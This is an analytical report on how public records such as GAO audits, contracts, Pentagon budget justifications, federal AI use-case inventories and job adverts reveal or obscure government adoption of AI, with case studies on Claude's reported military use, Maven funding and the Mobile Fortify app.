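Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can see more of the government's AI purchases than outside researchers can. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies and analyses 44 contracts and agreements dating from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO picked the four military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It was studying how agencies buy AI, not how well the public can follow those purchases, and it warned that the 13 cases do not represent all federal purchases. The cases show how records miss AI but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

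Agencies sometimes acquire AI they never asked for. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot as an extra. A solicitation written before that offer would not have mentioned a chatbot. Agencies can also acquire AI long after a contract is awarded, because suppliers keep adding AI features to commercial software that agencies already own. In such cases, the contract's date is weak evidence of when the agency adopted AI.

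Agencies can also buy AI through existing contracts. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted generative AI to help draft plans for protecting communities from natural disasters. Officials decided that a new contract would take too long and placed an order under an existing one. This restricted the AI terms they could include, so they could not require the supplier to test the product after the award. It also left outsiders with less to read, since a new contract would have needed its own statement of what the AI had to do. Agencies have a strong reason to use existing contracts, as senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award.

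Most of the contracts and agreements in GAO's sample were for services. When an agency subscribes to AI as a service, the supplier can change the model, and one subscription can cover several models. The contract doesn't show when the model changes or how many people use it. For one chatbot, NIPRGPT, the Air Force also worked through the Wright Brothers Institute, under an arrangement for transferring technology from industry and universities. A search for payments to well-known AI companies would probably miss this arrangement.

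Other transaction agreements leave a bigger gap in the records. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed one with each of four leading AI companies, with a ceiling of $200 million per agreement. GAO had found that such agreements risk being less accountable and transparent than ordinary contracts. The July agreements were public, but people can't tell from a ceiling and a broad purpose which offices used the models or for what.

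Even the full text of a contract may not show what the AI is supposed to do. The officials who run Maven's image-analysis programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, so that it could get new technology as quickly as possible. Their early contracts lacked the AI-related requirements needed to hold suppliers to account, and they added these later.

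Contract records can also suggest adoption that did not last or never happened. Veterans Affairs paid for software to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, then dropped it in January 2023 before it entered production. FEMA renewed the contract for its disaster damage assessment tool for 12 months, but by February 2026 officials were reporting that the agency had retired the tool. A renewal, like the one for Gotham, is therefore good evidence of use but not proof. The Army turned down a proposal to put targeting software in its XM-30 combat vehicles at about $300,000 per vehicle each year. A rejected offer like that normally leaves no award record, even if the Army wanted the software.

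### Claude before the Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Newspapers later reported that the forces had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's software. The case combines several of the gaps GAO described, since one company's AI reached the military inside another company's product.

The best early evidence was a company announcement on 7 November 2024, in which Palantir said that Claude had become available inside its AI platform earlier that month for American defence and intelligence agencies. The platform ran in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for cloud systems that hold secret information. The announcement showed that these agencies had a way to use Claude on classified work, but not which of them were doing so or in what kind of operation.

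The next public sign was one of the $200 million agreements of July 2025, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed directly with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Since March 2025 the Pentagon had also been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Someone searching for Anthropic's name would likely find the July agreement and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the military had begun trying out Claude in mid-2025.

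Checking Palantir's contract records would not have corrected the mistake. The Maven record names no language model, even though Claude became part of the Maven Smart System. The record also rules out subcontracting, but a contractor can often license another company's software as a component without treating that company as a subcontractor. This may also not be the relevant contract, since Palantir has several with the Pentagon.

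### What the press added

On 13 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, in the operation to capture Maduro. The article, which To Vima (2026) republished, cited people familiar with the matter. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Reuters said it could not immediately verify the account (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026).

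Axios then reported the same thing from two sources of its own. This strengthens the story, but perhaps not by much, because anonymous sources at two outlets could be the same people or have heard it from one another. A senior official also told Axios that Anthropic had asked whether the military had used its software in the raid, a question that caused concern at the Pentagon. According to Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift*, the exchange took place at a regular meeting between Anthropic and Palantir, and a Palantir executive came away believing that Anthropic disapproved. Scientific American reported that Anthropic disputed this reading.

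The Journal's article left out what Claude had done. It noted that AI tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones. Staff could have asked Claude to condense intelligence reports weeks before the raid, or used it while the raid was under way. Both would fit the statement that the military used Claude in the operation, but they would imply quite different levels of trust in it.

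### What the dispute with the Pentagon confirmed

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already arguing at the time of the raid. In autumn 2025 they had begun discussing whether to put Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. According to the district court, the department wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems.

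The quarrel brought out facts that neither side had wanted to discuss in public. On 6 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael said on a podcast that Anthropic had asked Palantir about the Venezuela raid. Fortune (2026) reported that he was alarmed to realise how much the department relied on Anthropic's AI. A week later Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed the route into military systems when he said that "our products are integrated with Anthropic" (Bloomberg Government, *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat*, 2026). Neither man's remark quite confirmed that anyone had used Claude in the raid.

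Court documents came closer than contract records to showing military use of Anthropic's technology. In a memo dated 2 March, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active military operations, although their contract with the department's main contractor allowed it. He said in a later declaration that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company supplying operational software. The district court also recorded as undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he did not object to it using Anthropic's tools in that situation.

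These passages match the conversation that Semafor described and Michael discussed on the podcast, though they don't name Venezuela. Together, they make it very likely that the Journal was right. Michael had a motive to exaggerate Anthropic's interference, but much less reason to invent the Pentagon's own use of Claude.

The courts split over whether the government's actions were lawful. Hegseth had used two statutes against Anthropic, which challenged each use in a separate court. On 27 August the California court found that the designation under one statute was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress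 any limits on his authority", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The vote was two to one. Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported in October that the company wanted all of the court's judges to reconsider.

The two courts did not disagree about the history of adoption. The Washington court wrote in April that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Outsiders could therefore date the start of military use with confidence only in 2026, about two years later, and only because the supplier sued the Pentagon.

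The orders to stop using Claude are better evidence of adoption than many purchase records, because they deal with work already in progress. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. State Department staff were told to "strip them out as a sub", which suggests that the department had Anthropic's technology through another company's contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause any work that used the company's AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's first response, however, was only to refuse a request to authorise Claude, which is evidence that someone there wanted it, but not that anyone was using it.

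Even Anthropic may not know what Claude did in Venezuela. The company told the Washington court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it could not directly see how the military used its models after deployment. This claim helped Anthropic argue that it could not sabotage the models, but the district court found that the government had offered nothing to rebut the company's evidence. The people best placed to describe Claude's role are therefore at the Pentagon and perhaps at Palantir.

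The contract records are also poor evidence of whether the military has since removed Claude. The 180-day period ended at the start of September 2026, but a Maven contract that never named Claude would look the same whether Palantir had replaced the model or kept it.

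## What can defence budget documents reveal?

Contract records usually appear after a purchase. Budget documents come earlier, while the Pentagon still has to persuade Congress to fund a system, so they explain more about what the system is for and how far along it is. They are probably the best public source on what the American military intends to do with AI. The most common mistake in reading them is to treat the sums as money already spent.

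### From the overview to a single programme

The Pentagon's budget documents include an overview book for general readers, which groups money under themes such as "Accelerating Innovation", and more detailed tables with a row for each programme. The P-1 table covers procurement, and the R-1 covers research, development and testing. The Pentagon sends the R-1 to Congress with the budget and posts it online, according to the preface to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

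The budget justification books, in which agencies explain each sum, are at the bottom. The Department of War's *Procurement, Defense-Wide* (2026) is the first of two volumes on procurement for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. For a research programme, a justification book normally describes the work, lists its funding for last year, this year and next year, and briefly reports what the staff achieved and what they plan to do.

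Each research programme has a number, known as a programme element. Understanding these numbers helps readers trace a programme's funding, which can be split between services. In an attachment to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the F-35 fighter's upgrade programme appears as 0604840F, 0604840N and 0604840M, where the last letter stands for the Air Force, Navy or Marine Corps. The Air Force's number accounts for only half of one $1.3 billion item. The attachment also lists about $8 million for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in the section on the defence industrial base, where few people would look for it, and that row doesn't mention AI.

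The tables also sort research programmes into "budget activities", which give a rough idea of their stage.

| Budget activity | What it normally pays for | Likely stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 01 to 03, research and advanced technology | Science and experimental equipment | Stated interest or early trials |
| 04, prototypes | Building and testing a prototype | Trial |
| 05, system development and demonstration | Engineering a chosen design for production | Trial, with deployment planned |
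| 06, management support | Test ranges, studies and administration | None in particular |
| 07, operational system development | Improving systems already in service | Deployment or later |
| 08, software pilot programmes | Writing, buying and running software | Any |

These labels can mislead. The 2027 request puts $16.3 billion for the defence industrial base under activity 07, although much of it would help manufacturers make products such as rocket motors, batteries and chemicals. Activity 08 is a bigger problem for anyone tracking AI. The Pentagon created it so that software teams would not have to change accounts when a product moved from development into use, but that change was one of the best clues to a product's stage.

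The written descriptions can fill some of the gaps. In the 2027 request, the Department of War asked for $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", software that lets drones work together. It wrote that parts of this software would mature "while being exercised against real systems", so development and trials evidently overlapped. The same request included $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems. The department apparently planned to buy large numbers of drones before it had finished the software for coordinating them.

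Officials who need money have a reason to admit weaknesses in budget documents that they would leave out of a speech. To justify new computing centres, the Pentagon described its existing AI chips as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that it had bought ad hoc. This is evidence that parts of the department already run their own AI hardware, and that the hardware doesn't work well together. However, officials seeking money have just as much reason to exaggerate these weaknesses.

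### Maven under several names

Tracking the Maven Smart System (MSS) through the budget requires searching for several names. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team and used that title in its early research tables. In 2023 the image-analysis work moved to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose budget is secret, and the agency made it a program of record the same year. The programme was becoming permanent, but someone watching only the public budget line would have seen the money disappear and might have concluded that the Pentagon had lost interest.

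MSS stayed with the Pentagon's AI office, in a budget line called Mission Command Applications. The Pentagon's 2027 request for this line was more than $2 billion, about eight times the 2026 figure. The budget documents attribute the latest increase to joint command and control moving from a "rapidly deployed product" to a program of record, according to Puresource News. That wording fits the other evidence that commands used MSS before it became a formal programme. Some of the new money may therefore replace licences that individual commands used to buy from their own budgets, in which case spending on MSS would rise by less than the budget line does.

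News reports differ on what period the money covers. In its total for 2027, the Department of War's *Overview* (2026) includes $2.3 billion for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, which passes targeting information to weapons across the services. ISS Tracker's *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* spreads the same sum over five years. The one-year reading fits better because the Mission Command Applications line alone is more than $2 billion for 2027.

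ISS Tracker also compares the request with earlier funding of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. That figure is almost certainly the raised ceiling on Palantir's 2024 contract, which runs until May 2029. Tom's Hardware described the rise in the ceiling as growth in investment, although the Pentagon had committed only about a quarter of it by September 2025.

Funding for MSS may soon move within the defence budget again. Tom's Hardware reported that the March 2026 memo on MSS gives the system a line in the Pentagon's multi-year spending plan and puts the Army in charge of all Maven contracts. If the funding moves with the contracts, future requests for MSS will appear in the Army's budget, and the old line could shrink sharply even if use of the software doesn't fall.

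### Two totals that don't make a trend

In 2025 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to the Department of Defense's *FY2026 Budget Request Overview Book* (2025). A year later it asked for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control (CJADC2). The two figures cover different things, so they are not directly comparable. The 2027 overview breaks its total down as follows.

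| Part of the 2027 total | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| "AI Arsenal", mostly computing infrastructure | 46.0 |
| Putting AI into military and business systems | 6.8 |
| MSS and the Joint Fires Network | 2.3 |
| AI research and development | 2.2 |
| Not itemised | 1.2 |
| Total | 58.5 |

This total no longer includes autonomy, which now has its own total of $54.0 billion, but it does now include command and control. The apparent trend depends on how these changes are adjusted for. Comparing the headline figures gives a fourfold increase. Adding autonomy back to the 2027 figure makes the increase more than eightfold, assuming that the two 2027 totals don't overlap. Leaving computing infrastructure out of the 2027 figure instead gives $12.5 billion, a fall of about 7 per cent. Choosing between these results would require matching individual programmes across the two years.

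The $46 billion also covers several years of investment but counts entirely towards 2027. The mandatory budget overview lists the same money as "Sovereign AI Infrastructure". The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists the AI Arsenal at only $29.5 billion. That figure covers procurement and research but leaves out operations and maintenance, which probably explains most of the $16.5 billion gap. It can't explain all of it, because the AI money sits in defence-wide accounts, which are separate from those of the individual military services, and the mandatory request for operations and maintenance in those accounts was $16.0 billion for all purposes. The report's figure also leaves out classified funding, which may account for some of the rest.

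Relabelling can distort a trend even when the headings stay the same. Once "AI" attracts money, managers have a reason to use the term for work they were already doing, and some exaggerate. A researcher can check for this by following one programme element over several years. If "AI" appears in the description but its number, funding and planned work barely change, the programme has probably just been relabelled.

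### The $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare

A budget request has no legal force. Congress normally passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends sums, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. The Pentagon then commits the money by signing contracts, a step called obligation, and pays the bills later. The Department of Defense's *FY 2025 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* shows, line by line, the sum in the printed request beside the sum after Congress's changes. Even a column headed "actuals" needs checking, since the 2025 "actuals" in the 2027 overview include $1.8 billion that a footnote describes as a planned allocation.

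Money requested in a defence budget may never be appropriated. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones and other autonomous systems, but only $1.0 billion of this was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was "mandatory" money, which depended on a separate bill under reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority.

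The mandatory budget overview calls the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance", so adding that figure to the group's budget would count the same money twice. Much of it would not buy AI. It includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and container platforms. The part most clearly about AI is the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, about 8 per cent of the total.

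By September the House, the Senate Armed Services Committee and the House Appropriations Committee had each backed the $1.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate committee also wanted to restrict the group's funds and the defense secretary's travel money until the Pentagon delivered overdue reports.

The separate bill did much worse. The House adopted a budget resolution, the first step towards reconciliation, with $60 billion for all of defence instead of the $350 billion the Pentagon wanted. The Senate did not vote on one before the midterm elections (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). House Republicans then told Santaliz that the full package had no chance of passing without spending cuts to offset it (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

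The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) tried another route in the draft bills it released on 16 November. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, describes an additional $3 billion for the group in the regular budget. If the committee also kept the original $1.0 billion, the group would get about 7 per cent of what the Pentagon requested. The summary calls it the "Defense Autonomous Working Group", so an exact search for the group's name would miss this reference. The summary also describes the drone money as spread across the military services.

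None of this had become law by early December. Temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December, and Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the size of the full-year defence budget was still unsettled. Anyone who cites $54.6 billion as American spending on autonomous warfare is therefore citing a request that Congress had mostly declined to grant.

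Passing the separate bill would not have guaranteed quick spending either. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated only half of the law's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Reconciliation money is also harder to trace. Congress provided some of the 2025 money for broad purposes and did not publish the usual report linking each provision to a budget line.

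### Secret lines and a clue about missiles

Some published budget lines reveal little beyond a name and an amount. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", which the Pentagon says will "accelerate disruptive capabilities". The details are available only to people with security clearance. Outsiders can tell that the Pentagon wants a large secret AI effort, but not whether it concerns cyber operations, nuclear forces or something else. It is also unclear how this money fits into the $58.5 billion. That total includes only $1.2 billion beyond the itemised amounts, so it can't include the full $2.4 billion as a separate item.

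Other rows in the public tables are titled only "Classified Programs". Congress sees more than the public does. The explanatory statement for the 2026 defence act, which the Senate Appropriations Committee posted, refers to classified annexes that set out budget items alongside the public tables. A public total for AI can therefore understate spending by leaving out secret work and overstate it by including things like buildings and ordinary software. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

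Public budget documents occasionally mention secret work. In June 2018, Phil Stewart of Reuters reported that the Pentagon had several classified programmes to develop AI that could help anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile and track mobile launchers. The few public details were in the Pentagon's budget documents, obscured by heavy jargon. One passage mentioned plans to extend the work on mobile launchers to the rest of the "4+1 problem sets", Pentagon shorthand for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus terrorist groups. A source told Reuters that the administration wanted to more than triple one programme's budget, to $83 million.

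The budget passage showed that a project existed and that the Pentagon wanted to expand it, but Reuters needed officials to explain that it involved AI and what the AI was for. Without those interviews, an outsider searching for "artificial intelligence" would probably have missed the passage. The story is evidence of research and a pilot project, but it does not show that commanders relied on AI to warn of a nuclear attack.

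### What other countries publish

China's government announces only a single total for defence each March and publishes no budget for individual weapons programmes, so CSET had to estimate AI spending from a share of contracts. Russia's federal budget includes a heading for national defence, but the government keeps much of the detail secret and has released less since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

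The United Kingdom publishes spending estimates, audited accounts and ratings of its largest defence projects, but nothing as detailed as the American justification books. Around the time of its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. Outsiders would have to piece together contracts, ministers' answers to Parliament and auditors' reports to find out how much of that money pays for AI.

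## How complete are governments' own lists of AI uses?

The United States publishes an AI use case inventory, which lists federal agencies' uses of AI. It is much easier to search than contracts and budgets, which only mention AI in passing. But it leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the entries from other agencies have large gaps.

### Who must report, and what

President Trump created the inventory by executive order in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. Each year civilian agencies send their lists to OMB, the White House budget office, and post public versions on their websites. The lists cover working, planned and recently retired systems, regardless of who built the AI or whether it is part of another product. OMB says agencies should include any entry they are unsure about and must post a notice if they have no AI.

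The exemptions cover most of the systems that matter for national defence. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to file. Other agencies leave out most basic and applied research, as well as any AI that is part of a "national security system", a legal category that includes government computer systems for intelligence, secret codes, military command and weapons.

Agencies can remove further entries from the public version if releasing them would conflict with the law or government policy. OMB doesn't accept embarrassment as a reason, but it doesn't ask agencies to publish how many entries they have removed. The Department of Justice says on its *AI Inventory* page that it withheld some details of its 2024 list as sensitive to law enforcement.

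An inventory entry is better than most contract notices for dating adoption because it gives the stage of development and the date when use or a pilot began. It also describes the AI's outputs and the problem it is meant to solve, and may name the supplier. It has no field for the price or the number of users. Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, explained in *AI in Action* (2025) that the 2024 edition linked some uses to particular contracts. The 2025 edition has a field for the supplier's name but none for the contract, so researchers have to find the contract themselves.

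### One total, two growth rates

The 2025 edition has 3,611 entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports a rise of 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69 per cent. Both calculations are right, but they start from different versions of the 2024 list.

On 17 December 2024, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. The departments of Justice, Transportation and Education were still missing, as FedScoop noted at the time. By 23 January 2025 the list had grown to 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to a later copy of OMB's page. The three late departments account for 360 of the 376 additional uses. The 69 per cent figure is the better one because it comes from comparing two nearly complete lists.

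Even 69 per cent overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's list grew from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much and that it was now reporting research projects it had previously left out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total rose by 51 per cent.

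The Energy Department's list of AI uses grew 330 per cent in 2025, from 79 entries to 340. Both the department and NASA had reported fewer uses in 2024 than in 2023, and their officials attributed the drop to a clarified definition of research, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some of the 2025 growth may reverse that drop.

The number of reporting agencies is also uncertain. Government Executive counts 56 that submitted lists, while Brookings counts 41 that documented uses. The larger number may include agencies that reported having no AI.

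### How many of the uses are in use?

Most of the entries don't describe working systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts the stages from OMB's own data file.

| Stage in the 2025 inventory | What OMB means by it | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or buying the AI | 1,479 |
| Pilot | A limited test | 440 |
| Deployed | The agency has authorised the AI or is using it | 1,040 |
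| Retired | The agency has stopped developing or using it | 314 |
| No stage in this count | | 338 |

These numbers fit Brookings' finding that nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a known stage were in pre-deployment or pilot. The share is about 65 per cent if retired uses are also left out. "Deployed" is also a loose category, because an agency can authorise a tool that hardly anyone uses.

It is hard to tell from the yearly lists whether a pilot became a working system. OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identifying numbers that would make it simple to follow a use from one year to the next, and some agencies don't assign them. Brookings instead matched uses by agency and name, and found just over 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. Agencies may have ended or renamed the rest.

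Brookings also found that some offices were unsure what to report and in how much detail. Most of the 2025 entries don't specify whether the agency or a contractor developed the AI. The lists leave out AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, brought into agencies.

An agency can use AI for years without publishing an inventory, so the lack of one doesn't show that an agency has no AI. The Small Business Administration published no inventory until spring 2026, although it had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021. FedScoop reported that GAO's auditors learned the agency had an internal list of 21 uses for 2024.

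### Who decides what is high-impact?

Agencies marked 445 of the 2025 entries as "high-impact", including 215 from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The label applies when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The 2024 rules were broader and covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" such outcomes.

Some sensitive tools have already lost their high-risk label under the narrower test. Of the uses that Brookings could match, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it. The 32 included nine at the Justice Department, among them tools for sorting threats reported to FBI field offices. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler pointed out to FedScoop that this can be difficult to judge when an officer looks at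 an AI's suggestion and then decides.

Another 110 entries are of kinds that the rules presume to be high-impact, but the agencies decided that these entries were not. One is ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps immigration officers extract information from records such as warrants. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reasoned that the tool's outputs were only "normalized address data", according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Officers can use an address to decide where to go, so 445 probably underestimates the number of uses that could seriously affect people.

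Agencies must answer extra questions about deployed high-impact uses, such as whether they tested the AI beforehand and whether people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of these uses lacked some of the required information. A use counts towards that figure if even one answer is missing, so the finding doesn't mean that 85 per cent had no safeguards.

This is hard to compare with the year before, which looks much better. Martorana reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 per cent of uses affecting rights or safety. However, an impact assessment is only one of the required safeguards, and the figure evidently came from the early 2024 list, before the Justice Department added 124 such uses. Friedler did notice that Veterans Affairs had published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025, but the inventory doesn't show whether the department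 has become less careful or is just disclosing less.

Researchers also need to save dated copies of these lists, because agencies revise them. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum safeguards for high-impact uses or stop using the AI, and FedScoop found that several changed their lists around that time. Some added detail, while others removed the high-impact label. The EPA's page for its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) lists a first release in February and revisions in April and May.

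### A chatbot for thousands on one line

For 2025, OMB named 20 common uses of commercial AI that an agency may report collectively. They include drafting documents, writing code, summarising reports and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. An agency with the same use in many offices can report it once, but must list any high-impact use separately.

An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. Each of those deployments could appear as one line in a separate file of commercial tools, while a small experiment gets a full entry. Agencies don't seem to apply the rule on commercial tools evenly, since Government Executive found 102 individual entries involving a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

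One of the 20 uses is managing security controls for information systems. AI that protects a sensitive civilian network could therefore appear only as a tick beside "cybersecurity", with no supplier or start date.

### The Pentagon's unpublished lists

Outsiders know the Pentagon's lists of its own AI work mainly through auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a list that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a forerunner of the Pentagon's present AI office, gave Congress in April 2021. It contained 685 budget projects and line items that included AI. Only 135 had appeared in that year's information technology budget, whose reporting rules exempt investments embedded in weapon systems.

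The centre left out all classified work and everything paid for from operations and maintenance accounts, because it didn't yet have all of those budget documents in searchable form. This probably tilted the list towards systems in development, since operations and maintenance money covers much of the cost of running systems that units already have. The number of missing activities could not be estimated.

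Even with inside access, GAO found no consistent definition of AI or way of tracking it across the 39 organisations it surveyed within the department. The centre told Congress that AI was hard to track because it is embedded in other systems.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon draw up a roadmap towards a complete inventory. According to its page on the report, GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after the Pentagon gave OMB a plan with milestones and dates. The closure does not show that the Pentagon ever finished the inventory.

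In 2026, GAO chose its military cases from a classified list of more than 200 activities, about a third as many entries as the 2021 list. The lower total does not mean that military AI shrank, because the earlier list counted budget accounts and excluded classified work, while the later one counted activities and was itself classified. GAO didn't explain how the Pentagon had chosen the activities on the later list. The two totals can't be combined or compared, and neither is a reliable count of the AI that American forces use.

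### Mobile Fortify in the press and on the list

One way to test an inventory is to check when it first lists a tool known from other sources. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that identifies people from their faces or fingerprints. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both parts of DHS, use it on people they stop. The table combines a timeline from the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025) with FedScoop's reporting and the official ICE entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*.

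| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | DHS analyses the app's effects on privacy, in a document not yet public |
| 20 May 2025 | ICE begins using the app, according to its later inventory entry |
| 26 June 2025 | The news site 404 Media reveals the app from a leaked ICE email |
| July 2025 | The DHS inventory does not include the app |
| 29 October 2025 | 404 Media reports that CBP has confirmed using it, while DHS refuses to confirm or deny its methods |
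| 28 January 2026 | DHS adds the app to its inventory |

The leak came about five weeks after ICE started using the app, and the official entry came seven months after the leak. Some of the delay was routine, because the inventory is annual and a government shutdown had pushed the deadline back from early December. But DHS also left the app out of its July list, which came out after the press had described the app. OMB encourages agencies to update their lists during the year but doesn't require it.

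Contracts are less useful for dating the app. Its facial recognition comes from the Japanese company NEC, which supplies CBP. ICE uses the technology through CBP and has no contract with NEC for it, so a search of ICE's contracts would not have found the supplier. The ICE entry gives no contract number or date, but it was the first official confirmation of NEC's role, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The leak provided earlier evidence of use, and the inventory added the supplier and an exact start date.

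In the ICE entry, DHS marked the app as deployed and high-impact but said that pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and the appeal process were still in progress. Officers had by then been using the app for eight months. DHS gave no figure for how often they used it. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app 100,000 times, which is much better evidence of routine use than the word "deployed". DHS also listed the app separately for CBP, so this one tool adds two entries to the national total.

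Mobile Fortify was already controversial by January 2026, so its omission would have been easy to notice. Less well-known tools may take longer to appear or never appear. A single case can show how late an inventory was in listing a tool, but not how many tools are missing.

### Britain's shorter list

Britain's closest equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their software. The government made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, whether or not they use AI. An assistant that helps officials draft internal emails would normally fall outside it. Departments can withhold records on grounds such as national security, so the published records are also least complete for the most sensitive systems.

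The British records can be more informative than American entries, explaining how staff use a tool, what data it needs and what could go wrong. But few were published at first, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that only 33 had appeared by January of that year. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 32 of 87 public bodies said they were already using AI. Some of their tools were probably outside the standard's scope, but the 33 records very likely didn't cover everything within it.

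The American inventory had 2,133 entries that January. It includes planned uses and back-office software that the British standard mostly leaves out, so the difference between the totals is poor evidence of which government uses more AI.

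## What do job advertisements and patents add?

Job advertisements and patents cover some organisations that official AI inventories leave out, including the Pentagon and its contractors. Both are signs of capacity, since an employer advertising for AI engineers wants people who can build or run a system, and an organisation applying for a patent has worked out a method, at least on paper. Both can appear years before anyone uses a system, and many advertisements and patents never lead to one.

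### What an advert can reveal

Employers have to describe a job well enough for suitable strangers to apply, so adverts are often more specific than contract records.

| Detail in the advert | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unit or place of work | Who uses the system | A contractor's engineers may work far from the users |
| Named software | The employer has it or expects to get it | The employer may just want people with similar experience |
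| Security clearance | The work involves secret information | Some staff need clearance only to enter the building |
| Duties | "Build" suggests development, while "maintain" suggests deployment | Recruiters copy text from old adverts |
| Conditions | "Contingent on award" means the company hasn't yet won the contract | The company may lose |

The duties are usually the most useful part of a job advertisement. AIS Career Center's *Operations Integrator/MAVEN Smart System* advertises for someone to connect new technology to the shared displays that commanders and intelligence staff use, deliver training, and "develop and manage use cases". The training duty is fairly good evidence of deployment, because employers rarely need someone to teach software that staff don't have. The work on use cases also suggests that staff were still finding out what the software was good for.

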